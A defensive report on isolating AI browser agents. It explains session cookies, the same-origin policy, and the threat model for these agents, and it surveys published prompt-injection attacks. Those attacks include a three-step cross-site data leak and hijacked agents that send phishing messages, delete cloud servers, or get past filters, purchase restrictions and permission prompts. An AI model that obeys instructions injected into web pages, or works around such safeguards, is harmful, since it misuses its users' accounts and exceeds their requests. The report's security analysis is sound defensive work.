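# Isolating AI browser agents from corporate networks and logged-in sessions, and assessing their blast radius

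## What a browser agent is and whose access it uses

A browser agent is an AI model that operates a web browser. A person describes a task in ordinary language, such as finding a hotel for next weekend or filling in an expenses form, and the model reads web pages, clicks, types and navigates until it has finished. Some browser agents are built into a browser, as with OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. Some are extensions added to an existing browser, like Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, and others run in a browser on a remote server.

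Older browser automation ran scripts that fixed every click in advance. A browser agent chooses each click after reading the page, so it can handle sites nobody scripted it for, but the page's text can also change what it does next. If an attacker wrote that text, the agent may follow the attacker's instructions with whatever access the browser has, including the accounts it is signed in to, the internal sites it can reach, and sometimes the files on the machine.

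### One step of the loop

*CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for restricting browser agents, describes how an agent works in repeated steps. In each step, software around the model captures the state of the current tab, as a screenshot, a text snapshot of the page's structure, or both, and sends it to the model. The model returns an action from a fixed set (click, scroll, go to an address) with any detail the action needs, such as a button's number. The browser carries out the action, the page changes, and the next step begins with a new capture.

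The text snapshot comes from the Document Object Model (DOM), the tree of elements that a browser builds from a page's code. Text snapshots and screenshots miss different things. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) point out that an agent that reads only the DOM can miss words inside an image, which an agent that works from screenshots will read. If an agent uses both, an attacker can put text in either place.

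With either kind of capture, an agent may read content that a user watching it cannot see. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products in January and February 2026, and all seven read text that the user had scrolled out of view. ChatGPT Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read invisible page elements.

A browser agent acts through basic operations such as clicks. A click specifies only a screen position or an element number, so the same click may open an email or delete it, depending on what is there. Meng and colleagues contrast this with agents that call a mail service through dedicated functions named "send" or "delete", which an administrator can allow or forbid individually. A rule about clicks can't separate these operations in the same way, because the click itself doesn't identify which one it will trigger.

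### Sessions, cookies and ambient authority

HTTP, the web's basic protocol, is mostly stateless, meaning a server handles each request without remembering the one before. Sites use cookies to remember that somebody has logged in. *Cookies*, the working draft of the standard (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), gives the usual example, in which the server's reply includes a short string, SID=31d4d96e407aad42, that the browser stores and returns with later requests to that site. The server uses this otherwise meaningless string as a key to look up what it has stored about the visitor, including the visitor's identity. This signed-in state is called a session, and it can survive many browser restarts if the server sets the cookie's expiry date far enough ahead.

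A browser decides whether to attach a cookie mainly from where the request is going, regardless of whether a person or an agent clicked. When an agent clicks on "Inbox", the request carries the same cookie as the user's own click would, and the mail server returns the user's mail. The agent needs no password and never has to see the cookie. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested this by asking agents about pages that looked different to a signed-in user, and the answers from all seven products reflected the signed-in version. Atlas, when run as a full agent, first needed the user to switch it to a "logged in" state, and that setting then persisted. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports the same automatic reuse of cookies in the products the firm examined, which it does not name.

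Security researchers call this ambient authority, meaning access that a program has because of where it runs, without anybody having granted it for the task. Lecture notes from Purdue University describe it as authority that is "automatically exercised, but not selected". With cookies, Bingler and colleagues explain, the address in a request identifies what is wanted and the cookie supplies the permission, and the two can come from different parties. An attacker who gets the browser to request an address the attacker chose borrows the user's permission. The standard term for a program in the browser's position is a confused deputy.

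The problem predates AI. In a cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in. One of the better defences is a cookie setting that tells the browser to withhold a site's cookie when a different site triggered the request. This does little against an agent, because an agent can open a bank's address directly, as a user does from the address bar. No other site triggered that request, so the draft standard treats it as coming from the bank's own site, and the browser attaches the cookie.

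Cookies are only one source of ambient authority. Some internal company sites accept any visitor whose machine is on the company network, so an agent's browser on that network can reach them just as an employee's can.

### Instructions hidden in pages

In an indirect prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation. The agent reads them while carrying out an innocent request from the user, so the attacker never addresses the agent directly.

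Trail of Bits' auditors built a harmless example. They posted a snippet on GitHub, written as a reminder to an AI assistant that it worked for corporate users and should prefer a passage of "company context" to outside sources. The passage described Yuri Gagarin stepping onto the Moon in July 1961, and an agent that had read the snippet then claimed that Gagarin was the first man on the Moon. The snippet also included an instruction to describe the document as a guide to butterfly species if anyone asked for a summary, so the user would have had little reason to look at it more closely. The example contained no malicious code, and the browser worked as its makers intended.

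*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains why prompt injection works. The user's request, the product's standing instructions and the text of the page all reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it processes, and models do not reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", took the name from SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a form runs as a command in a database. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Nobody has an equally dependable way to do this for a language model, because its usefulness comes from following instructions in ordinary prose.

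Developers can train a model to ignore commands that it finds in pages. Roesner and Kohlbrenner put plain instructions on a test page and asked each agent to do what the page instructed. Atlas in agent mode complied, but Claude for Chrome, Comet and Gemini in Chrome refused. The researchers caution that this is weak evidence of safety, because they didn't try the sophisticated injections that skilled attackers use. Training makes an injected instruction less likely to work, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a locked-down network port does.

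### Why the same-origin policy does not stop the agent

Browsers have faced hostile pages for decades, and their main defence is the same-origin policy. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, defines an origin as the combination of scheme, host and port in a web address. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of one site are therefore different origins, and so are a company's main site and its mail server. Code from one origin generally cannot read another origin's data, but it can send requests there, because ordinary links would not work otherwise.

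If a user has a bank's site open in one tab and an attacker's page in another, the same-origin policy stops the attacker's script from reading the bank balance. Barth's opening example is a document on an honest server behind a firewall, which a script from outside should not be able to read through the browser of someone inside. The policy therefore protects both logged-in accounts and internal networks, and much everyday security depends on it.

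The same-origin policy restricts code in pages, but it has never applied to the user, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into a form in another. A browser agent that can act on pages can do the same. Text from the bank's page enters the model in one capture and leaves as keystrokes a few steps later. The browser treats those keystrokes as a user's typing, and the same-origin policy has no means of tracking that the words came from another origin.

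Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that in such products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection. They carried out a cross-origin theft on ChatGPT Atlas, and found the preconditions for one, but no working injection, in Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet. Other products were much less exposed. Firefox's AI Mode gave the model only the text of the outer page, and only after the user pressed a button, and the model could not act on the page. That design is safe, but it rules out tasks such as booking a hotel. The gap in the policy exists because agents can carry information from site to site as a person would, which is the ability people want.

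### Three conditions for theft, and the blast radius

Willison names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an AI agent:

1. The agent has access to private data.
2. The agent reads untrusted content.
3. The agent can send information out.

An employee who is signed in to webmail and a personnel system might ask the browser's agent to summarise a supplier's page. The agent can reach private data in every account with a live session. Untrusted content can come from the supplier's page, including any comments or advertisements on it, and from the inbox, since a stranger can write to it. The agent can send information out through any form or message box. As Willison notes, it can also do so just by loading an image or a link, because the request can carry stolen text in the address. Meng and colleagues agree that browser agents meet all three conditions with only their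 basic tools for viewing and operating pages. An ordinary logged-in browser is already in this state when the agent starts, even if no one has misconfigured anything.

The three conditions cover only data theft, but an agent can also do harm by deleting a mailbox or approving a payment, without sending the attacker anything. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar cites a broader version called the Agents Rule of Two. It replaces the ability to send data out with the ability to change anything outside the agent, and allows an agent at most two of the three properties. This is the better test for a browser agent because it is built to act on websites by clicking.

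An agent's blast radius is everything it could read, change or send with its access if it were hijacked. Its size does not depend on the task. An agent asked to summarise an article has the same blast radius as one asked to pay an invoice if both run in the same browser with the same sessions and nothing else limits them. Meng and colleagues describe an attack on OpenAI's Operator in which the user's task concerned a public GitHub page, but the attacker stole a private email address from the user's account at Hacker News, an unrelated discussion site.

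McKerchar advises security teams to assume that an attacker will take over the model and to contain the damage with controls outside it. This seems a sound way to plan, though a more resistant model is still useful because it is hijacked less often. Resistance doesn't reduce the blast radius of the hijackings that still happen, but an organisation can do that itself without waiting for the model's developer.

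### Where the agent runs, and two rules

Shapira and colleagues sort browser agents into three arrangements. An agent in the user's own browser inherits the user's open sessions. An agent in a separate browser on the same machine starts without the user's cookies but has the machine's files and network access. An agent in a hosted browser runs on a remote machine, usually created for one task and then destroyed, and starts with neither the user's sessions nor the user's files. An agent in either of the last two arrangements gains a session as soon as somebody logs it in.

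Two rules would remove most of the access described so far. The first is to keep browser agents off workstations inside the corporate network, so that they don't gain access from the machine's location. The second is to keep them out of production sessions, meaning signed-in sessions on live systems. An organisation can follow one rule and break the other. A hosted browser logged in to the payroll system follows the first rule but breaks the second, and a browser with no signed-in sessions on an office laptop breaks only the first.

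Both rules have drawbacks. Trail of Bits' auditors recommend something close to the second, that an agent's tools should not authenticate as the user. They concede that this removes much of the convenience that makes these products attractive. For example, an agent can't move a meeting without access to somebody's calendar.

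## How web pages take over browser agents, and how often they succeed

To move a meeting, an agent has to read a calendar and then change it, and an attacker can exploit both operations. In January 2026, Trail of Bits published a threat model for browser agents that sorts such operations by where the data comes from and where it goes. Most attacks researchers have demonstrated fit this model, whichever product they targeted.

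### Trust zones and the data that crosses them

A trust zone is a part of a system whose contents all deserve the same degree of trust. Trail of Bits' auditors count four in a typical browser agent:

- The chat context is the conversation, together with the software and stored state that run the agent on the user's side.
- Third-party servers usually means the model itself, when another company runs it remotely. Data that reaches these servers has left the user's control.
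- Browsing origins are the sites the user deals with. Each is a separate zone with its own private data.
- The external network is the rest of the internet, including attackers' pages and documents.

The agent's tools carry data between these zones, and the auditors sort the risky movements into four classes of violation.

| Class | Where the data moves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| INJECTION | From the external network into the chat context | The agent opens a page or PDF that an attacker wrote |
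| CTX_IN (context in) | From a browsing origin into the chat context | The agent reads the user's inbox |
| REV_CTX_IN (reverse context in) | From the chat context into a browsing origin | The agent logs the user in to a site |
| CTX_OUT (context out) | From the chat context to the external network | The agent opens a web address that contains words from the conversation |

"Violation" is a strong word for these, since an agent does all four during ordinary work. The serious harm comes from combining them. INJECTION alone can plant a false belief, such as that Gagarin walked on the Moon. INJECTION and CTX_OUT together can leak the conversation, and adding CTX_IN can leak whatever the user's accounts hold. These three classes correspond closely to Willison's three conditions for data theft.

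REV_CTX_IN covers harm that involves no theft at first. The auditors built a page containing a login link to an attacker's account, like the links some sites email to users in place of a password. When a user asked for a summary of the page, the agent opened the link and silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. A user who mistook the account for their own and typed something private there would have given it to the attacker.

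### How a cross-site leak works

The auditors' main demonstration took a user's name from one site and sent it elsewhere, in three steps:

1. The user asks the agent to summarise a document that the attacker posted online. Text in the document tells the agent to treat a request for a summary as a request to carry out the attacker's instructions. This is the INJECTION.
2. The agent opens a different site, where the user is logged in. The browser attaches the user's cookie, the site greets the user by name, and the name enters the chat context. This is CTX_IN.
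3. The agent builds a web address that includes the name and opens it. This is CTX_OUT, and anyone who can observe the request can read the name.

The auditors compare this attack to cross-site request forgery, in which the same-origin policy usually stops the attacker's script from reading the reply to the forged request. An agent gives the attacker more, because it reads the reply and can pass it on.

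The three steps need not happen close together. Browser agents keep an interaction history, which *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes as a record of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses at every step. An agent that reads a payslip early in a session may therefore still have the figures in its history when it later opens a hostile page.

Some variants don't need a second account. In one, the agent searched the web for nearby restaurants, inferred the user's city from the results, and opened a web address containing the city's name. In another, the attacker sent the victim a direct message on Instagram. When the victim asked for a summary of the latest message, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other conversations and sent them out, in some cases through Instagram's own chat. In those cases, the hostile text, the private data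 and the channel used to send it out were all on one site, so a rule that kept sites apart would not have stopped the theft. Slack, GitHub and many other services also show their users text written by strangers.

The auditors also got data out through sites the agent was allowed to contact, so blocking the attacker's server would not have been enough either.

Trail of Bits withheld the products' names because the vendors declined coordinated disclosure, and it didn't report how many attempts failed. Its results show that these attacks worked on several products, but a buyer can't tell which ones or how reliably.

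### What each product can read

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven named products and found large differences between them. One test covered frames, which let a page display part of another site inside itself, as many advertisements do. When asked about the page, ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode, Gemini in Chrome, Claude for Chrome and Comet all read frames from other origins. Brave's Leo, Copilot in Edge, Firefox's AI Mode and Atlas outside agent mode read no frames, not even harmless ones from the page's own site.

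Copilot ignored frames, but it was the only agent that freely read several tabs from different origins. Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Leo read tabs from different origins only after the user had added them to the request. Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome could read what a user had typed into a password field, even though the screen showed only dots.

The researchers' attack worked on Atlas in both directions. In one version, a malicious outer page took content from a frame belonging to another site. In the other, a malicious frame took content from the page around it. The second is more worrying because many sites carry advertisements, while sensitive sites often refuse to appear inside other sites' pages or don't receive the user's cookies there. The University of Washington, where both researchers work, likens the attack to an advertisement on an email site taking information from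 the user's emails.

In these tests, only Claude for Chrome, a browser extension with permission to work on every site, could run its own code inside a page. The researchers got it to change the background colour of a frame from another origin. That change is harmless, but the same tool could run any other code there. On their project page, they single out this extension for particular caution.

One of their attacks needs no injected instruction. Several agents save past chats and draw on them later, without reliably tracking which site a fact came from. Near the end of the experiments, the researchers asked Comet which animals a fictional Alice liked, and it listed seven, gathered from past conversations and pages. If a user visits a fake banking site that gives a false telephone number, the agent may recognise the site as a fraud at the time, but still offer the number weeks later when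 the user asks how to ring the bank. Training a model to refuse commands in web pages would not prevent this, because the fake site only has to state something false.

Brave, Google and Microsoft sent the researchers thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report, saying it lacked an end-to-end prompt injection, and Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington's later account. The researchers had no working injection for Gemini, Claude for Chrome or Comet, but by August another team had one for each.

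### The Black Hat demonstrations

Michael Bargury and Stav Cohen of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, presented attacks on five products at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August 2026. They call this family of attacks PleaseFix. Their main technique is "intent collision", which Zenity describes as hiding instructions in ordinary content so that the agent acts for the attacker while carrying out the user's routine request. The victim doesn't have to click on anything suspicious.

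| Product | What the attacker planted | What the agent did | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | A calendar invitation | Sent local files to the attacker and took over the user's 1Password vault | Perplexity blocked access to local files, and the researchers got past the block twice |
| ChatGPT Atlas | A comment under a popular post on X | Sent phishing messages from the user's WhatsApp account and placed an Amazon order | OpenAI acknowledged the report, but the flaw remained unpatched in August 2026 |
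| Claude for Chrome | An email | Copied the user's Gmail, shared their Google Drive and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts | Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", and the flaw remained unpatched in August 2026 |
| Gemini in Chrome | False entries in the browsing history | Deleted live servers in the user's Amazon Web Services account | Google patched every flaw that Zenity reported |
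| Edge with Copilot | False entries in the browsing history | Leaked the user's browsing history | Microsoft left at least one reported flaw unpatched |

Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes the attacks, and SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* reports the responses of OpenAI and Anthropic. SC Media, which covered the talk, reports that only Google, of the five companies, patched everything. The others told Zenity that they couldn't reproduce some flaws, didn't think them worth fixing or had seen them before.

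The attack on Claude for Chrome (also known as Claude in Chrome) began with a request to summarise the latest emails, one of which contained instructions that the user could not see. The attacker then used the extension's ability to run code in open pages to copy the inbox and share the victim's Drive files. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker could also get into the victim's Slack and X accounts by triggering a sign-in or password reset and having the agent watch Gmail for the verification code. Zenity says the attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. An organisation that lets an agent into a mailbox should therefore count every account that can be reset through that mailbox as part of the blast radius.

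In *Grand Theft Atlas*, Zenity Labs' researchers call Atlas the most hardened browser agent they had tested. It could not open files or services on the user's machine, refused some pages, and asked for confirmation before sensitive actions. They still took it over with a single comment on X. When a user asked Atlas to sign them up for a newsletter mentioned in a post, the comment led the agent to the attacker's page. The agent then went to WhatsApp's website, read the contact list and messaged everyone on it.

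In the Amazon attack, Atlas filled the basket and changed the delivery address, but a restriction stopped it from pressing the final purchase button. It then used Rufus, Amazon's own shopping assistant, to place the order. By the time of the talk, OpenAI had already announced that it would retire Atlas, SC Media reports, but the same workaround could affect any agent that relies on a list of forbidden clicks.

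Comet's file access shows that a narrow fix can be hard to get right. Perplexity had blocked addresses that point to local files before Zenity (2026) published its first findings about Comet in March. The researchers got past the block by writing such an address in a different form, then again by adding a suffix that the filter did not handle. SC Media reports that Perplexity has since fixed the flaw behind the talk's demonstration in which a calendar invitation led to control of an entire PC.

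Another group of attacks went through localhost, the address a computer uses to reach programs running on itself. Developers often run databases and coding tools there with little protection because they assume only the person at the keyboard can reach them. Comet opened localhost pages freely. Gemini and Edge tried to block them, but the researchers soon found ways around the blocks. Comet and Gemini each gave the attacker a command line on the victim's machine, and Edge corrupted a whole database. SC Media, however, reports that the researchers could not get Gemini to tamper with local files and had trouble getting it to open a malicious address at all.

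Zenity has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it announced a $125 million funding round in the same week. It chose which attacks to show, and its summary doesn't say how many attempts failed. Still, Google patched what Zenity reported and paid a $1,000 bounty, and Perplexity changed its product, which suggests the flaws were real. In *PleaseFix*, Bargury (2026) argues that the weaknesses are design choices and that the vendors' main protection is the model's safety training. The Atlas result is some evidence against the claim about safety training, because Atlas also had several safeguards outside the model that the attackers had to get around.

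### False games, forged commands and consent pages

LayerX, another browser security company, built an attack called BioShocking into a puzzle page modelled on the video game *BioShock*. The page rewarded wrong answers, such as five for two plus two, so the agent learned that "wrong" actions earn points. The last puzzle told the agent to copy login credentials from the user's work repository on GitHub and hand them over. LayerX tried this on Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude for Chrome, and all six complied.

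This was a controlled test with a plain text file of credentials, and the user had to ask the agent to play a game on a stranger's page, so it is less alarming than an attack that starts with an email summary. According to LayerX, OpenAI's product is fixed, Perplexity closed or ignored the report, Anthropic's patch failed, and the other three vendors did not reply.

LayerX also found a more traditional flaw. Claude for Chrome accepted commands from any script running on a claude.ai page without checking whether Anthropic had written the script, so another extension could give Claude commands even if it had no declared permissions. *Open Sesame!*, a newsletter article, describes LayerX's demonstration, in which Claude found a file labelled "Top Secret" in Google Drive, shared it with an outsider and deleted the evidence. Anthropic released a patch on 6 May 2026, the day before LayerX published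 the flaw as ClaudeBleed. LayerX's researchers got past the patch within three hours by switching the extension to the mode in which it acts without asking.

Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model*, describes a related bug, ShadowPrompt, which let any website send Claude a prompt as though the user had typed it. The extension trusted every subdomain of claude.ai, and one of them hosted a third-party CAPTCHA component (a test to tell people from bots) that had its own flaw. Borah, who works for a company that sells AI security, distinguishes such bugs from the authority an agent has while it works. Installing updates promptly deals with bugs like ShadowPrompt, which Anthropic has fixed, but the agent keeps its authority over the sessions that made the bug worth exploiting until somebody reduces it.

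A hijacked agent can also expand its own access, or the attacker's. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies pages that lead an agent to approve an access request on another site. In one example, the user asks for a summary of an update about billing exports. A note on the page says the export can't proceed until somebody clears an access review, and a link leads to a consent screen on a second site where the user is signed in. The note reads like routine office procedure, so the agent may click the approval button as part of its task. The approval can outlast the browsing session, so closing the browser may not end the attacker's access.

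### Reading an attack success rate

A demonstration shows that an attack can work, but not how often. To measure that, researchers run many attacks and report the attack success rate, the share in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. The rate means little unless readers also know how many attempts the attacker had, how the attacker wrote the injections, and whether the product's safeguards were on.

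The number of attempts matters because a test may count an attack as successful if any one of several tries works. An attack that succeeds 1% of the time on a single try succeeds about 10% of the time over ten independent tries. Two developers could therefore report rates of 1% and 10% for equally resistant models.

Borah cites Anthropic's report that added safeguards cut the success rate of injections against its Chrome extension from 23.6% to 11.2%. Those figures date from the extension's introduction in 2025, so they are of historical interest but should not be used in a risk assessment for a current model. Developers publish newer results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model's release. A buyer should take the rate from the card for the exact model in use and check that it comes from tests in a browser.

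Attack success rates for other kinds of agent can be very different. In *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 as non-browser agents that called tools for email, files, databases and cloud servers. Each model faced 500 attacks in each of two modes, with no added defences. The average success rate was 84.8%.

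Attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the models chose each tool call as they went along, and 79.05% of the time when they wrote a complete plan first. Planning seems to have helped by giving the model something to check suspicious instructions against, though DeepSeek-V3 was slightly more vulnerable with a plan. The 84.8% success rate is best read as a warning about what can happen when an agent has powerful tools and only the model's judgement protects them. It is not an estimate for a current browser product, because the attacks were carefully written, the models were undefended, and newer models have since replaced some of them.

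How often an attack succeeds probably depends most on the attacker's method. A fixed set of test injections measures resistance only to those injections, and a developer can train a model until it passes. A real attacker can study the defence and keep rewriting the text, which is known as an adaptive attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). The attacks used automated search and human attackers, and they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of most of those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

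The twelve defences were research proposals, and a company that monitors its product and updates it quickly has advantages that a published defence lacks. The result is still a good reason to discount any low rate measured only on a fixed test set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner call prompt injection an arms race for the same reason.

### Repeated exposure

A low rate per attack can still add up to a high chance of trouble. Let p be the probability that one exposure to an attack succeeds. The agent resists that exposure with probability 1 − p. If n exposures are independent, it resists all of them with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

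1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each exposure independently has a 1% chance of taking over the agent, the chance of at least one takeover in 100 exposures is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The chance passes 50% at the 69th exposure.

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

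The 1% is a round number chosen for illustration. An exposure is one encounter with an actual attack, and most pages contain none. Suppose that one page in 10,000 carries an injection, and that 50 employees each have an agent that reads 200 pages a day. Together the agents read 10,000 pages a day and encounter one attack on average, so they reach 100 exposures in 100 working days. Estimating n this way is hard because attackers choose their targets, and a payroll department may receive far more hostile email than the average office.

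The formula assumes that exposures are independent, but in practice they often aren't. If one of 100 injections always works on a certain model and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks one of the 100 at random and sends it to an agent running that model 100 times still has only a 1% chance of at least one success, while the formula gives 63%. More generally, when exposures share an unknown success rate because they use the same text or face the same model, the chance of at least one success is lower than the formula gives for the average rate.

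If one injection in 100 works on every agent and the rest never work, an attacker who picks one at random and posts it where 100 employees' agents will read it has a 1% chance of hijacking all 100. The expected number of hijackings is one, the same as if each agent had an independent 1% chance of being hijacked, but an organisation would have much more trouble with 100 on the same morning than with a few spread over a year.

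The formula can understate the risk in two other ways. An adaptive attacker learns from failures, so p can rise with each attempt. A successful attack can also leave something behind, such as the false history entries in Zenity's attacks, which stay until the user clears the history and can mislead the agent in later tasks. But a vendor that notices a new attack can retrain the model or block the page, which lowers p for everyone. The formula is therefore best used as a rough check on whether a rate that looks small still poses a small risk at the planned scale of use, not as a forecast.

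### The vendors' reply

In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams and social engineering and calls it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The comparison is also an argument for using agents despite the risk. Companies give employees email even though people fall for scams every day. They train their staff, limit what each person can do alone and respond quickly when something goes wrong, and on this view they can treat agents the same way.

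OpenAI tries to find attacks before criminals do. Its post on hardening Atlas describes an update made after its own automated attacks uncovered a new class of injections. The update included a model trained against such attacks and stronger safeguards around it. Fortune reported that Atlas launched with a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without the user's credentials, and a Watch Mode intended to keep users in control on sensitive sites. Anthropic blocks its extension from some categories of site, including financial ones. Google has built several defences into Chrome.

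The arithmetic partly supports the vendors. If 1% of injections get past the model, and a second safeguard independently stops 90% of those, the success rate falls to 0.1%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 exposures drops from 63% to about 10%. A third safeguard like it would cut that chance to about 1%.

The safeguards' failures are again not independent, so multiplying their separate failure rates will tend to make the combination look stronger than it is. An attacker who controls the agent can look for a way past the next safeguard. The attack on Atlas hijacked the model, then used it to help get round the purchase restriction. With ClaudeBleed, LayerX's researchers switched off the permission prompts. Safeguards that the agent can't influence are the exception. In logged-out mode, for example, an agent that was never signed in to the mailbox has no mailbox session to misuse,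 however thoroughly an attacker controls it.

Prompt injection also differs from scams in scale. Employees differ, so an email that fools one often fails with the next. Agents that run the same model have largely the same weaknesses, so an injection that works once may work across a whole company. The vendors' case is convincing for an agent that compares hotel prices without being signed in to anything, since the worst result is probably a bad recommendation. For an agent that can open a mailbox or delete servers, even a 0.1% attack success rate may be too high, and Kohlbrenner advises anyone whose browser holds their credentials not to trust these systems yet.

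## Where the agent's browser runs

An attacker can steal much less from a browser that holds no credentials, and the simplest way to get one is to give the agent its own browser. Trail of Bits recommends that developers run an agent's tools in a separate browser instance or a minimal browser engine, where they can't use the person's cookies, history or stored site data. If a task needs an account, the person has to log in again inside the agent's browser, which is inconvenient but makes granting access a deliberate choice. Where that browser runs determines what else the agent can reach.

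### Six places to run it

A browser profile is a separate store of cookies, saved passwords, history and extensions. An agent is least isolated when it runs in the profile the user works in every day, as is usual with an extension like Claude for Chrome.

A dedicated browser profile starts empty. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* suggests using one without access to sensitive accounts, partly because the agent's screenshots capture whatever is visible in its tabs and become part of the conversation. Setting up a profile is quick and free, but it separates little besides accounts. The dedicated and everyday profiles belong to the same operating-system user, so the agent's browser can upload the same files and paste from the same clipboard. If the user turns on browser sync in the new profile, their saved passwords will be copied into it. An agent that controls the whole desktop can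 also open the everyday profile from the browser's menu.

A separate operating-system account has its own files and permissions. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) describes a Windows 11 feature that gives an agent its own standard account and a separate desktop, called an agent workspace. The feature is off until the user enables it. Windows then keeps the agent out of the user's files except where the user grants access. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) lists the folders on offer as Desktop, Documents, Downloads, Music, Pictures and Videos, so granting access can expose nearly all the files that many people care about.

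A container gives a program its own view of the machine's disk, network and running processes. A virtual machine simulates a whole computer with its own operating system. A hosted browser runs on a provider's remote machine.

The table below shows what a hijacked agent can reach from each place its browser might run. The entries apply when the attacker controls the agent's choices but has not exploited a flaw in the browser or operating system. The last column covers other people who use the same machine. Documents that colleagues share online belong under cookies, since any signed-in session can open them.

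| Where the browser runs | Cookies | Saved passwords | Clipboard | Local files | Programs listening on the same machine | Other users' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | All of the user's | Yes, through autofill | Yes | Any the user can open, unless the product blocks it | Yes, unless the product blocks it | Only what file permissions allow |
| Dedicated profile | Only from logins in that profile | Only those saved or synced there | Yes | Same as the everyday profile | Same as the everyday profile | Only what file permissions allow |
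| Separate operating-system account | Only from that account's logins | Only those saved there | No, if the account has its own desktop session | Its own, plus any folder the user shares | Yes, unless the product blocks it | Only what file permissions allow |
| Container | Only from logins inside it | Only those saved inside it | Only if the viewing software passes it across | Only folders somebody mounts | Those inside it, and the host's if network settings allow | No, unless containers share a folder |
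| Virtual machine | Only from logins inside it | Only those saved inside it | Only with clipboard sharing on | Only shared folders | Those inside it, and the host's if network settings allow | No, unless machines share a folder |
| Hosted browser, destroyed after each task | Only from logins during the task | Only those somebody supplies | Only if the viewing software passes it across | Only files somebody uploads | Only those on the remote machine | No, if the provider gives each task its own machine |

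A separate account protects files better than it protects local programs. All accounts on a machine share localhost, so the agent's account can reach a developer's unprotected database as easily as the developer's own account can. A virtual machine on an office laptop normally shares the laptop's network connection, so it can usually still reach internal company sites.

### When a page also attacks the browser

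A prompt injection doesn't require a flaw in the browser. In a browser exploit, code in the page uses such a flaw to run the attacker's own program on the machine. Once that program is running, limits on the agent's tools don't help, because the attacker no longer needs the agent.

Trail of Bits warns that an attacker can combine prompt injection with a browser exploit. Most AI browsers, like Chrome and Edge, are built on the open-source browser Chromium, and Trail of Bits reports that many agentic browsers use builds that are weeks or months behind on security patches. Chromium's fixes are public, so an attacker can study one, work out the flaw it repairs, and write a web page that exploits that flaw in any browser that hasn't taken the update. A hidden line in an email then gets the agent to open the page.

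Trail of Bits focused on attacks against the agent and did not name products or give exact delays. Chromium Drift, a public dashboard, tracks how far the major Chromium browsers lag, but a version number is only a rough guide. In a discussion on Brian Lovin's website, one commenter pointed out that Vivaldi looked old because it follows Chromium's Extended Stable schedule, a slower release cycle that still gets security fixes. Another objected that a one-day snapshot doesn't show how long a browser usually lags. A buyer would learn more by asking the vendor how many days it took to ship the last few urgent Chrome fixes.

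The lag may also be getting riskier. Google's *Chrome stronger with every update* reports that language models now generate candidate fixes for most Chrome vulnerabilities. If that leads to more fixes, sooner, a browser that is a month behind is missing more of them than it used to.

Organisations that build their own sandbox can also end up with an outdated browser. OpenAI's sample code specifies an exact version of Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, and each Playwright version installs a matching browser build. This makes runs repeatable, but the browser isn't updated until somebody changes the version number.

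Suppose a page does exploit an out-of-date browser. The attack has to get through several layers:

1. The attacker's code starts in a low-privilege process that Chromium uses to display pages.
2. A further flaw lets it out of Chromium's own sandbox, and it can now run programs as whichever account started the browser.
3. To get any further, those programs have to attack the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices for every other program.

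Containers and virtual machines differ at the third layer. A container is a group of ordinary processes that the host's kernel allows to see only part of the machine. All containers on the host share that kernel, so an attacker who finds a flaw in it can take over the host and every other container. A virtual machine has its own kernel. An attacker who breaks that kernel controls the virtual machine, but still needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that simulates the hardware, to reach anything else. Hypervisors do have flaws, but they expose much less to attack than a kernel, which accepts several hundred kinds of request from any program.

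Windows' agent workspace is closer to a container. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* describes it as a separate Windows session that isolates the agent but is more efficient for everyday operations than a full virtual machine. The efficiency comes from sharing the running system, so one flaw in the Windows kernel could break the isolation. Containers on a Windows or Mac laptop are often better isolated than usual, because Docker Desktop, the software most often used to run them there, puts them all inside a Linux virtual machine, but that virtual machine often has access to some of the laptop's folders.

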